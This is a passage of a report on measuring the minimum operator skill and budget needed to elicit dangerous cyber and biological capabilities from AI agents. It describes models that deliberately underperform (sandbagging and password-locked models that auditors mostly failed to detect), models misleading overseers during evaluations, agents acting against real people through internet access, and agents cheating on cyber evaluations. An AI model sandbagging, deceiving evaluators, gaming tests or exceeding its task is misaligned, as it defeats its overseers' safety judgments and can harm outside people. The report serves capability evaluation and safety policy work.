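If the floor requires a 50% chance of success, these results suggest that it is the ability to build a scaffold, though expert prompting is sufficient if the threshold is 10%. But 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The nine successes with standard tools are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 68%, so standard tools may already be enough to succeed half the time. The plain request never succeeded, but its true success rate could still be as high as 15%, by the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the number of attempts.

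The cumulative design can also mislead, because the runs with standard tools used expert prompts too, so they can't show whether the tools would have worked with a plain request. If they would, the operator has to install an agent but needs no knowledge of the field. Testing this requires extra runs that combine the tools with a plain request. Sperisen and colleagues did something close to this when they gave Claude Code their cyberattack exercises.

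### How AISI runs elicitation experiments

Elicitation is partly a craft, so two teams can get very different results from the same model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, is meant to make the work easier to repeat and compare. Under the protocol, testers set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a small pilot. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report failed experiments, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

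The protocol also includes a warning about data leakage, which happens when testers tune their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. Chance alone will give the scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically score around 42%. On fresh tasks, that prompt would average 30%.

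To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) passes on AISI's advice to split the tasks three ways. Testers explore freely on two to five tasks, tune their methods on another 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. When tasks are scarce, this split makes the final score imprecise. AISI used 70 cyber tasks to compare open-weight models, and splitting a set that size would leave at most 21 for the final score, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks available for exploring and tuning is usually what matters.

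The network also asks testers to record the settings they discarded. These records are important for estimating the expertise floor, because a successful prompt may be one sentence long, and only the record of failed attempts shows whether it took an hour or a month to find.

Testers also have to decide which failures to repair. METR's guidelines (2024) separate spurious failures, which testers may patch even in the final run, from real ones, which they may try to fix only using the development tasks. That distinction makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but when testers are measuring the minimum skill an operator needs, whether a failure is spurious depends on the operator. Each repair adds a little of the tester's skill to the result, as when RAND's researchers worked around hung processes.

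AISI also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attackers. It says attackers differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing power they can afford. A plain request could then represent an amateur, and a system of several agents working together could represent a well-funded group. AISI describes this idea but gives no results for any particular type of attacker.

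Some developers make a similar commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on whether their elicitation matches what likely attackers could manage. One policy scored 75% on this point because the company promised to base its elicitation effort on the resources of the attackers it had in mind. The policy lost marks because the company did not say what those resources were or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which attackers a test represents.

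### How much elicitation adds

AISI's protocol says that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute, the computing used to create the model. The figure goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They ran no experiments of their own, but took published results and converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

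gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute a model would need to do equally well without the added technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple |
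|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Teaching it to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on several tests | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Running it as an agent | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |

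These gains are mostly lower limits. Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques gave a gain of more than 5 and some more than 20, so "between five and twenty" wrongly suggests an upper limit. They had little confidence in any single estimate, and each applies to one technique on particular tests. The table is now most useful as a record of how much people could get from the models of that time with very little engineering, since the first two techniques required only a better prompt.

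Developers have since built some of this into the models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) used the same unit to estimate the benefit of training models to reason at length before answering. It put the gain on science and mathematics tests at about 10, with a plausible range of 1 to 100. This measures developers' work rather than testers', but the training also lowers the skill a user needs. Users no longer have to know to ask for step-by-step reasoning, so a plain request now gets part of what once took expert prompting.

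More recent work on scaffolds measures running costs instead. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models across the scaffolds on a public leaderboard. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy, which they equate to roughly two years of falling prices. However, a scaffold that helped one model sometimes harmed another, and some specialised scaffolds may have been too closely fitted to their tests. The 100-fold figure can't be converted into training compute, so it neither confirms nor replaces the 2023 estimates.

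More elaborate software doesn't always elicit more capability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two companies' coding agents with METR's own simpler scaffolds and found no significant difference in the length of tasks the models could complete. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code outperformed the simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples, and Codex outperformed the scaffold it was compared with in only 14.5%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a level that is harder to build will score higher, so they have to run every level to find the easiest one that works.

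### When testers elicit too little

Under-elicitation occurs when testers lack the skill, time or access to bring out what a model can do. If tests at the early levels fail because of a clumsy prompt, the capability may first appear with a custom scaffold, and the evaluator will set the minimum skill at that of a software engineer when a competent amateur could have elicited it. If tests at every level fail, the evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the capability.

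Some cybersecurity evaluations have made large errors of this kind. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, recall that Meta originally reported success rates of 5% on one type of memory attack and 24% on another in CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Zero then made simple changes to the agent and reached 100% and 76%. On a set of capture-the-flag challenges, the original testers reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o, and another team reached 92% after five weeks of work.

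AISI acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do. It often can't fine-tune the models, doesn't give them as much compute as they could use, and doesn't always build a custom scaffold. Two weeks of AISI's work on one agent raised the agent's score on development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

Evaluators can check how well their methods find abilities by trying them on models whose abilities they already know or by inviting other people to get better results.

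### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password revealed each model's true ability, so the researchers could measure how much of it other methods recovered. On tasks that called for long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples.

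The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the researchers fine-tuned on answers from a weaker model, performance stayed below the true level no matter how many answers they added. Good examples of a dangerous task have to come from somebody who can do it, so fine-tuning may require as much domain skill as the task itself, at least from the person who writes the examples. It also becomes less reliable once a model knows more than the people testing it.

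A model could also underperform on a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging and would make a dangerous model look safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team at AISI prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless given a password, and the other three were given odd but harmless habits. A second team had to find the underperformers.

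With 160 person-hours and no ability to train the models, the second team judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three that were not underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it got two right, which is still worse than guessing. Fine-tuning on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every underperforming model, but the team couldn't use this to identify them because the same training also improved some of the others.

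Recovering a missing ability matters more for estimating the skill floor than explaining why it was missing. If fine-tuning on one worked example recovers the ability, anyone who has that example and can fine-tune the model can use the ability. However, training on tasks where the models weren't holding back did not recover it, so testers who avoid the dangerous task altogether may not recover anything.

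These experiments may understate how hard elicitation can be. Researchers had trained the models to follow a simple rule, and abilities might be harder to elicit from a model that hid them for reasons of its own. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that hidden knowledge was too easy to elicit from earlier test models, and built one that is more resistant to both prompting and further training.

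In 2025, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. The search could not detect a model that reasoned this way without writing it out, and it did not cover models from 2026. By October 2026, Finke and colleagues could cite recent models that had misled their overseers during evaluations. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model would hide an ability, although misleading an overseer is a different behavior.

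### Competitions to elicit more

An open competition tests whether outsiders can get more from a model than the evaluators did. In March 2025, Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI, entered AI agents alongside human teams in two hacking competitions. Petrov and Volkov report the results and the work that went into some of the agents.

| Agent | Preparation | First event (20 challenges) | Second event (62 challenges) |
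|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 | Not entered |
| Claude Code | Off the shelf, with a prompt for hacking challenges | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's earlier research agent | Built for a previous study | 14 | 2 |

Palisade chose challenges for the first event that it expected its earlier agent to solve about half the time. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so an evaluation based only on the earlier agent would have substantially underestimated AI capabilities. The prize pool was $7,500, far less than a human trial costs.

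Taken alone, the first event suggests that the minimum skill is very low, since an off-the-shelf agent did as well as one that took 500 hours to develop. The gap in the second event suggests the reverse, but it arose because about two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade's setup for Claude Code wasn't designed to do. Fixing that would probably have taken far less than 500 hours. When a model fails at one level of effort, evaluators should check whether a single missing part caused the failure before concluding that the task requires the skill of the next level.

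Competitions miss whatever the most skilled people keep private, so a competition score is a lower limit on what is possible. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although another joined uninvited. Competitions also suit some dangers better than others. Hacking puzzles are harmless enough to publish, but it would be irresponsible to offer the public a prize for the best help with a biological weapon.

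### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Developers have the strongest reason to test with fine-tuning before they release an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. They can't withdraw the model later, so they need to know what a capable adversary could make it do.

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as training a model from scratch, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the cost of the compute used to train GPT-4 at about $50 million, so those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. Many individuals could afford the lower sum, though neither includes labour or the cost of obtaining good examples.

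The locked-model experiments show how a worst-case test can underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic assessed Claude 3's abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons partly by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with weak examples limit what such a test can prove. If the older model couldn't do a task well, training on its answers might have held the newer one below its true ability. An adversary with better examples could then have gotten more out of the model than the test did.

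A worst-case test can also go too far to be useful for finding the minimum skill an attacker needs. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model's existing behaviour more likely from training that gives it new behaviour. In the second case, much of the skill came from whoever supplied the training data. The resulting model may be just as dangerous, but an attacker without comparable data couldn't reproduce it. Evaluators should therefore report, along with the score, where the training data came from and how much expertise it took to produce.

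### Where the method breaks

Experts can't forget what they know when they imitate novices. A biologist who types a naive question will still notice a wrong answer and draw on experience when deciding whether to try again. Evaluators can limit this effect by writing the prompts in advance and forbidding follow-ups, or by reusing prompts that real novices wrote. But a fixed script removes the novice's chance to learn from mistakes, so it can overstate the minimum skill needed.

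Testing without a human operator can create the opposite error, overstating what novices could get from the model. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often score below the models they use, so a good result from a plain request doesn't guarantee that a novice would get it. The method works best for tasks that an agent carries out from start to finish.

Real people may not match any level. A single scale from plain requests to fine-tuning ranks engineering effort, so it has no clear place for an excellent programmer who knows no virology. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the biological detail in their prompts. A fuller test would vary subject knowledge and engineering effort separately, but it would need many more runs.

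The estimate can also go out of date without any change to the model. The 17-hour agent in the first Palisade competition took a skilled person to design, but once such an agent is public, other people need only install it. Evaluators should record both how much skill it took to discover a technique and how much it takes to reuse it. The skill needed for discovery is the minimum on the day of the test, but if the technique gets out, the minimum becomes the skill needed to reuse it.

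AI models are also starting to discover some elicitation methods. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that scaffolds built by stronger models improved a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, much more than scaffolds the smaller model built for itself. An operator may soon be able to ask one model to build a scaffold that elicits another model's capabilities.

A result that takes experts and a custom scaffold today is an early warning of what less skilled people may manage later. AISI sees some promise in using elicitation experiments to make such forecasts. For the same reason, Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, with protections taking effect while a model's measured abilities are still below the dangerous level. How wide the buffer should be depends on how quickly techniques spread, which a test on a single day can't measure.

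## How agent software and computing budgets replace operator skill

An operator can get better results from a model without learning anything about the task, by installing better software or paying for more computing. Novices with chatbots nearly always failed RAND's harder cyberattack exercises, but an off-the-shelf agent could later complete them easily. Better software and more computing probably both contributed to this change.

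### The same task with a chatbot and with an agent

Suppose a beginner tries a capture-the-flag challenge in which a practice website hides a short piece of text. She describes the site to a chatbot and asks what to try, and it suggests a program and a command. She has to install the program, run the command and paste the output back into the chat. If the program stops with an error, she has to notice, work out which lines of the message matter and copy those too. After two hours she may have a dozen half-finished ideas, and she has to remember which she has ruled out.

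With an agent, she types one request and waits. The agent runs the program, reads the error, corrects the command and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times, until it finds the text or uses up its budget. The table lists what she still has to do in each case.

| Job | With a chatbot, the person | With an agent, the person |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses among suggestions and keeps track of what she has tried | States the goal |
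| Running commands | Installs programs, types commands and copies the output back | Allows the agent to run them |
| Reading errors | Notices the failure and picks out the relevant lines | Steps in only if the agent stalls |
| Retrying | Decides whether to go on and repeats each step | Sets the budget |
| Checking | Judges whether the result is right | Does nothing if the task has an automatic test, and otherwise judges the result herself |

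The software does this by repeating a loop. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of all steps so far. The model writes out its reasoning and names an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends it all back. Researchers call this basic design ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting".

An agent's record of its earlier steps eventually becomes too long for the model to read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise those steps whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. With summaries, an agent can work on one problem for millions of tokens. A failed attempt that might have made a beginner give up then just costs a little money.

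### Custom and packaged scaffolds

A custom scaffold requires a programmer who understands both the model and the task to write the loop, choose the tools and test the instructions. A packaged scaffold, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, only has to be installed, because the company that makes it has already done that work.

In 2024, general-purpose agents were poor enough that customizing them for a task made a large difference. AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* describes a test in which agents had to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. The researchers modified the general agent AutoGPT for the task, and their version was significantly more accurate than the original, though its best score on the hardest level was only 22%.

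AISI found a similar advantage on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. It compared the strongest model in a basic ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent built by outside developers. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, an operator running a new generation of models in the basic scaffold still got worse results than one running the previous generation's best agent.

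By late 2025 the gap had narrowed. This could mean that newer models need less help from their scaffolds because they are better at planning and tracking their own work. AISI also suggests that the gap may have narrowed because the benchmark has become too easy to separate good agents from very good ones, or because developers have not yet built scaffolds that suit the newest models.

AISI spent two weeks on custom engineering for a cyber agent and improved its performance by nearly 10 percentage points. The team changed the tool that runs commands, restructured the agent for longer tasks, and rewrote its instructions, partly to describe known attack patterns. The improved scaffold solved 25% of the development tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed, so work that had cost $100 would cost about $13. If the team tuned the scaffold on the development tasks, the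 gains could be smaller on new ones.

Comparisons from 2026 suggest that packaged software now performs about as well as the simple scaffolds that evaluators use. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the same biological programming task with both. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored within 1.6 percentage points of their results in a ReAct scaffold. The researchers made only one attempt with each combination of model, software and instructions, so they could have missed a moderate difference. METR's comparison on software tasks also found no significant difference, which makes the result more believable.

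The third model in the comparison, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, did far worse in packaged software. With a full scientific paper to work from, it scored 71.9% in the ReAct scaffold but zero in Claude Code, probably because it had trouble calling Claude Code's tools. An operator who picked that combination might conclude that the model was useless. Recognising the mismatch and trying other software takes some skill in using AI, but no knowledge of biology.

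Neither 2026 comparison included a scaffold that experts had spent weeks adapting to the task. Gundlach and colleagues found that specialised scaffolds can be about 100 times cheaper for the same accuracy, so custom work may still save a lot of money. If so, an operator who can't build a scaffold could sometimes make up for it by spending more on tokens.

### How results improve with the token budget

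AISI's most thorough measurements of the effect of spending use "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack, and later raised the estimate to about 20.

UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best run in these tests reached step 22. The gain of up to 59% from a larger token budget, mentioned earlier, came from the same tests. An operator would only have to use a newer model or raise the token budget to get these improvements.

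The improvement with budget was log-linear, which means that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the score. In symbols,

score = a + b log₁₀(T)

where T is the number of tokens, a sets the starting level and b is the gain from a tenfold increase. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so each doubling adds 0.3b whether the budget goes from 1 million tokens to 2 million or from 50 million to 100 million.

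AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Fitting the formula to those figures gives a b of about 18 percentage points. The table extends the line to larger budgets and assumes that 50 million tokens cost $10, roughly the average cost of a run at that limit in AISI's tests.

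| Token budget | Success rate on the fitted line | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 |
| 250 million | 42.5% | $50 |
| 1.25 billion | 55% | $250 |

Each row adds 12.5 percentage points to the success rate and costs five times as much as the row above it. Going from 5% to 30% costs less than $10, which almost anyone can afford. Gaining another 25 points costs $240 more per attempt. The last two rows are extrapolations, and the trend must eventually flatten because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

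The same arithmetic shows that money is a poor substitute for a better model. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59% when its budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, its average would rise from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. If each further tenfold increase added the same number of steps, completing all 32 would take about 70 billion tokens, nearly 700 times the largest budget in the test. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that no ordinary budget would have been enough.

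A few months later, newer models finished the range with no more than 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The Mythos version also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. In the earlier tests, the newest models tested had completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

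Six successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three successes with a rate of about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% rate would be enough for an operator who can afford to run the agent repeatedly.

Like RAND's exercises, the ranges have no active defenders. AISI notes that they also lack defensive software and that agents face no penalty for setting off alerts. These conditions favor an agent that tries hundreds of things. On a monitored network, each extra attempt would give someone another chance to notice, so a larger computing budget could help less or even hurt.

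An agent that needs no supervision may also do things its operator didn't ask for. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed most of its testing by October. A novice would probably also find it hard to keep agents within their task, since a government institute needed new controls to do so.

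### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI also measures the effect of budget by a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

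The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. It also depends on experts' guesses about how long many of the tasks take, because AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks.

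Budget matters more on long tasks because they take more work. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The tokens required rose in proportion to human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, even when the agent wastes few of them. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

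A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's cyber tests, about 8% of tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but had been solved at least once by 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million might conclude that those tasks still required a skilled person to guide the model, when the model could have solved them without one for a few more dollars.

The token budget also affects how fast the expertise floor appears to fall. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so the trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI keeps the lower limit for some comparisons because, with larger budgets, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate their horizons. The lower limit makes sense for tracking models over time, but a determined operator has no reason to stay within it.

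### Results outside cybersecurity

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets help with other kinds of work. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five difficult benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each condition. They deliberately used a simple scaffold and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right. In the other half, they told it only that the answer had been saved.

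The table compares results at the budget evaluators usually allow with results at the larger budget. Some benchmarks started with much larger budgets than others, so the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated from the published averages.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
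| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose only slightly, but its budget also grew by less than half. HealthBench is the exception, since more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. These gains are averages, and they varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the standard deviation across models was almost as large as the average gain, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

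The newer models improved mostly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably, but they didn't always use fewer tokens. An operator with a new model and a small computing budget may therefore see only part of what the model can do.

### When the agent cannot check its work

AISI attributes the contrast to whether an agent can check its own work. A coding agent can run the code and see whether it fails, and a hacking agent can test whether it has gained access. An agent that gives medical advice has no patient to examine, so it can't tell whether more thinking has improved the answer.

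This explanation is plausible but doesn't fully account for the HealthBench results. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models their scores, the larger budget still added only 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 without that feedback. If the models' only problem were that they couldn't check their answers, the scores should have helped more. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the automatic grader may not have given better answers higher scores. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that their scaffold may not have suited the task.

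Feedback made a much clearer difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the models keep submitting answers raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Real users rarely get this feedback. Finding the hidden text in a hacking challenge confirms that the solution worked, but nobody can confirm that a laboratory protocol works without trying it.

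Scoring rules can hide this problem. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An operator who can't recognise the good answer would get the lower score.

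A simple calculation shows how much that recognition can be worth. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of being right and the attempts are independent. Among ten attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If a model makes ten independent attempts at a task, each with a 20% chance of success, an expert who always recognises a right answer succeeds 89% of the time. A novice who picks one of the ten answers at random succeeds 20% of the time, no better than with a single attempt. If the task has an automatic test, the novice also succeeds 89% of the time. A larger token budget can therefore replace almost all of the operator's domain skill on tasks with an automatic test, but very little of it on tasks where the operator has to judge the answers.

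Agents may learn to choose the best answer themselves. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that asking a language model to pick the best of several answers can recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. Results look less promising for protein structure prediction, where *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that leading coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts.

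Scientists who use coding agents report a similar shift. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners had agents update ageing scientific programs. The agents made the software faster and easier to maintain, but much of the human effort moved from writing code to verifying results. That change helps an expert, but a novice may have been unable to do either job, and the agent has taken over only the coding.

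Agents can also produce results that look like successes but aren't. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A person who relies on a test won't notice when an agent passes it without doing the work, though someone who knows the field may.

### Rebuilding biological AI tools

The biological programming task described above was part of a larger experiment that AISI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In the study, published in October 2026, Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested how far agents can replace a whole team of specialists. They asked coding agents to rebuild AI tools for biology, most of which take expertise in both biology and machine learning to create. For comparison, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, a project to rebuild the protein prediction system AlphaFold2.

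Some developers publish a description of a tool but keep the program private, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that this protection may fail if an agent can reconstruct the tool from public information. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues more broadly that coding agents weaken a distinction biosecurity researchers used to make, between chatbots that help novices and specialised biological models that help experts. Coding agents could help people modify or build specialised models that they couldn't have made themselves.

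Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose three tools for agents to reproduce. ProteinMPNN designs a sequence of amino acids to fit a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures, and the agents had to reproduce only its simplest function. The third designs small molecules, and its developers have never released it. Each agent got training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It had no internet access.

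The score is the rebuilt tool's result on one measure, as a percentage of the original tool's result. The table gives the average score from three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent's model | Molecule design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
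| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Average cost per attempt, all models | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

Scores above 100% don't mean the agents built better tools, because the agents could concentrate on a single measure while the original developers had many aims. For the molecule tool, that measure was the share of chemically valid outputs, and scores could not vary much. The ProteinMPNN task was more demanding, but the models may have seen the original code during training. An automated review found signs of this in 17 of 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecule tool. Neither success therefore shows that agents can rebuild a difficult tool they have never seen.

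No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score by returning known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% of the original's score in its best attempts, but almost none of its structures contained beta sheets, a common building block that appeared in 98 of 100 structures from the original. Neither problem was visible from the score alone, and noticing them took knowledge of proteins, or at least the idea of comparing the outputs with real proteins.

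The agents may also have had too little computing power for the task. When the researchers ran the original RFdiffusion3 training program under the same limits, without adjusting its settings, it scored zero, while the original ProteinMPNN program reached 89%. The agents' failure on RFdiffusion3 is therefore weak evidence about what an agent could do with a larger budget.

Giving agents only a paper's abstract hindered them less than one might hope. For ProteinMPNN, they averaged 84.5% with the abstract alone and 92.2% with the full text. Scores for the molecule tool were nearly equal in the two conditions, and scores for RFdiffusion3 varied too much to compare.

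The test doesn't show that a novice could rebuild these tools. Specialists chose the tools, supplied the right training data and gave each agent a way to measure its progress. A novice would have to do this alone or trust the agent to do it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely only on keeping code private, and see a case for examining controls on sensitive data more closely. Because the agents were given their data, the experiment doesn't measure how much such controls would slow anyone down.

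### When money becomes the barrier

Once software does the technical work, the remaining question for many tasks is how much each success costs. Irregular, an AI security company that worked with AISI on its budget tests, proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an average attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c / p.

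The average cost of a success usually falls and then rises as the budget for each attempt grows. In an invented example, attempts that cost $2 succeed 2% of the time, so a success costs $100. Attempts that cost $10 succeed 25% of the time, so a success costs $40. If attempts that cost $60 succeed 40% of the time, a success costs $150, because much of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. An operator who can recognise success therefore spends least by stopping each run near the budget with the lowest cost per success and starting again. Finding that budget takes some experimentation, but no knowledge of hacking or biology.

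Running AI agents on cyber exercises costs little. AISI reports that its most expensive runs at the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60, and Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Almost anyone who owns a computer could afford this. Evaluators pay far more than attackers because they have to run many tasks many times to estimate a success rate, while an attacker may need only one success.

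Work that continues in a laboratory costs much more. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, discusses a project in which Anthropic had Claude design proteins that attach to chosen targets. Laboratory tests confirmed working designs for 14 of 15 targets. Claude ran specialised tools that protein designers already use, guided by a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to choose tools, filter designs and avoid common failures. Anthropic published the prompt, so people who couldn't have written it can now use it.

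The main run took 12,500 hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $31,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Horsman guesses that testing the designs cost more than $100,000. A well-funded group without a protein designer could now attempt such a project, but not a lone amateur.

Computing costs should keep falling, and AISI expects capabilities that are too expensive today to become accessible as token prices drop. If prices halved every year, the $250 attempt in the earlier table would cost about $31 after three years, even with no improvement in the model. Cheaper tokens would reduce the total cost less for projects like the protein one, where most of the money probably goes to the laboratory.

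## The extra skill needed to get past safeguards

Better software and bigger budgets help an operator only if the model does what they ask. With a protected model, an operator needs to meet two separate minimum skill levels. The bypass floor is the skill needed to make the model cooperate, and the use floor is the skill needed to use a capability once it does. A bypass, often called a jailbreak, is any method of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block.

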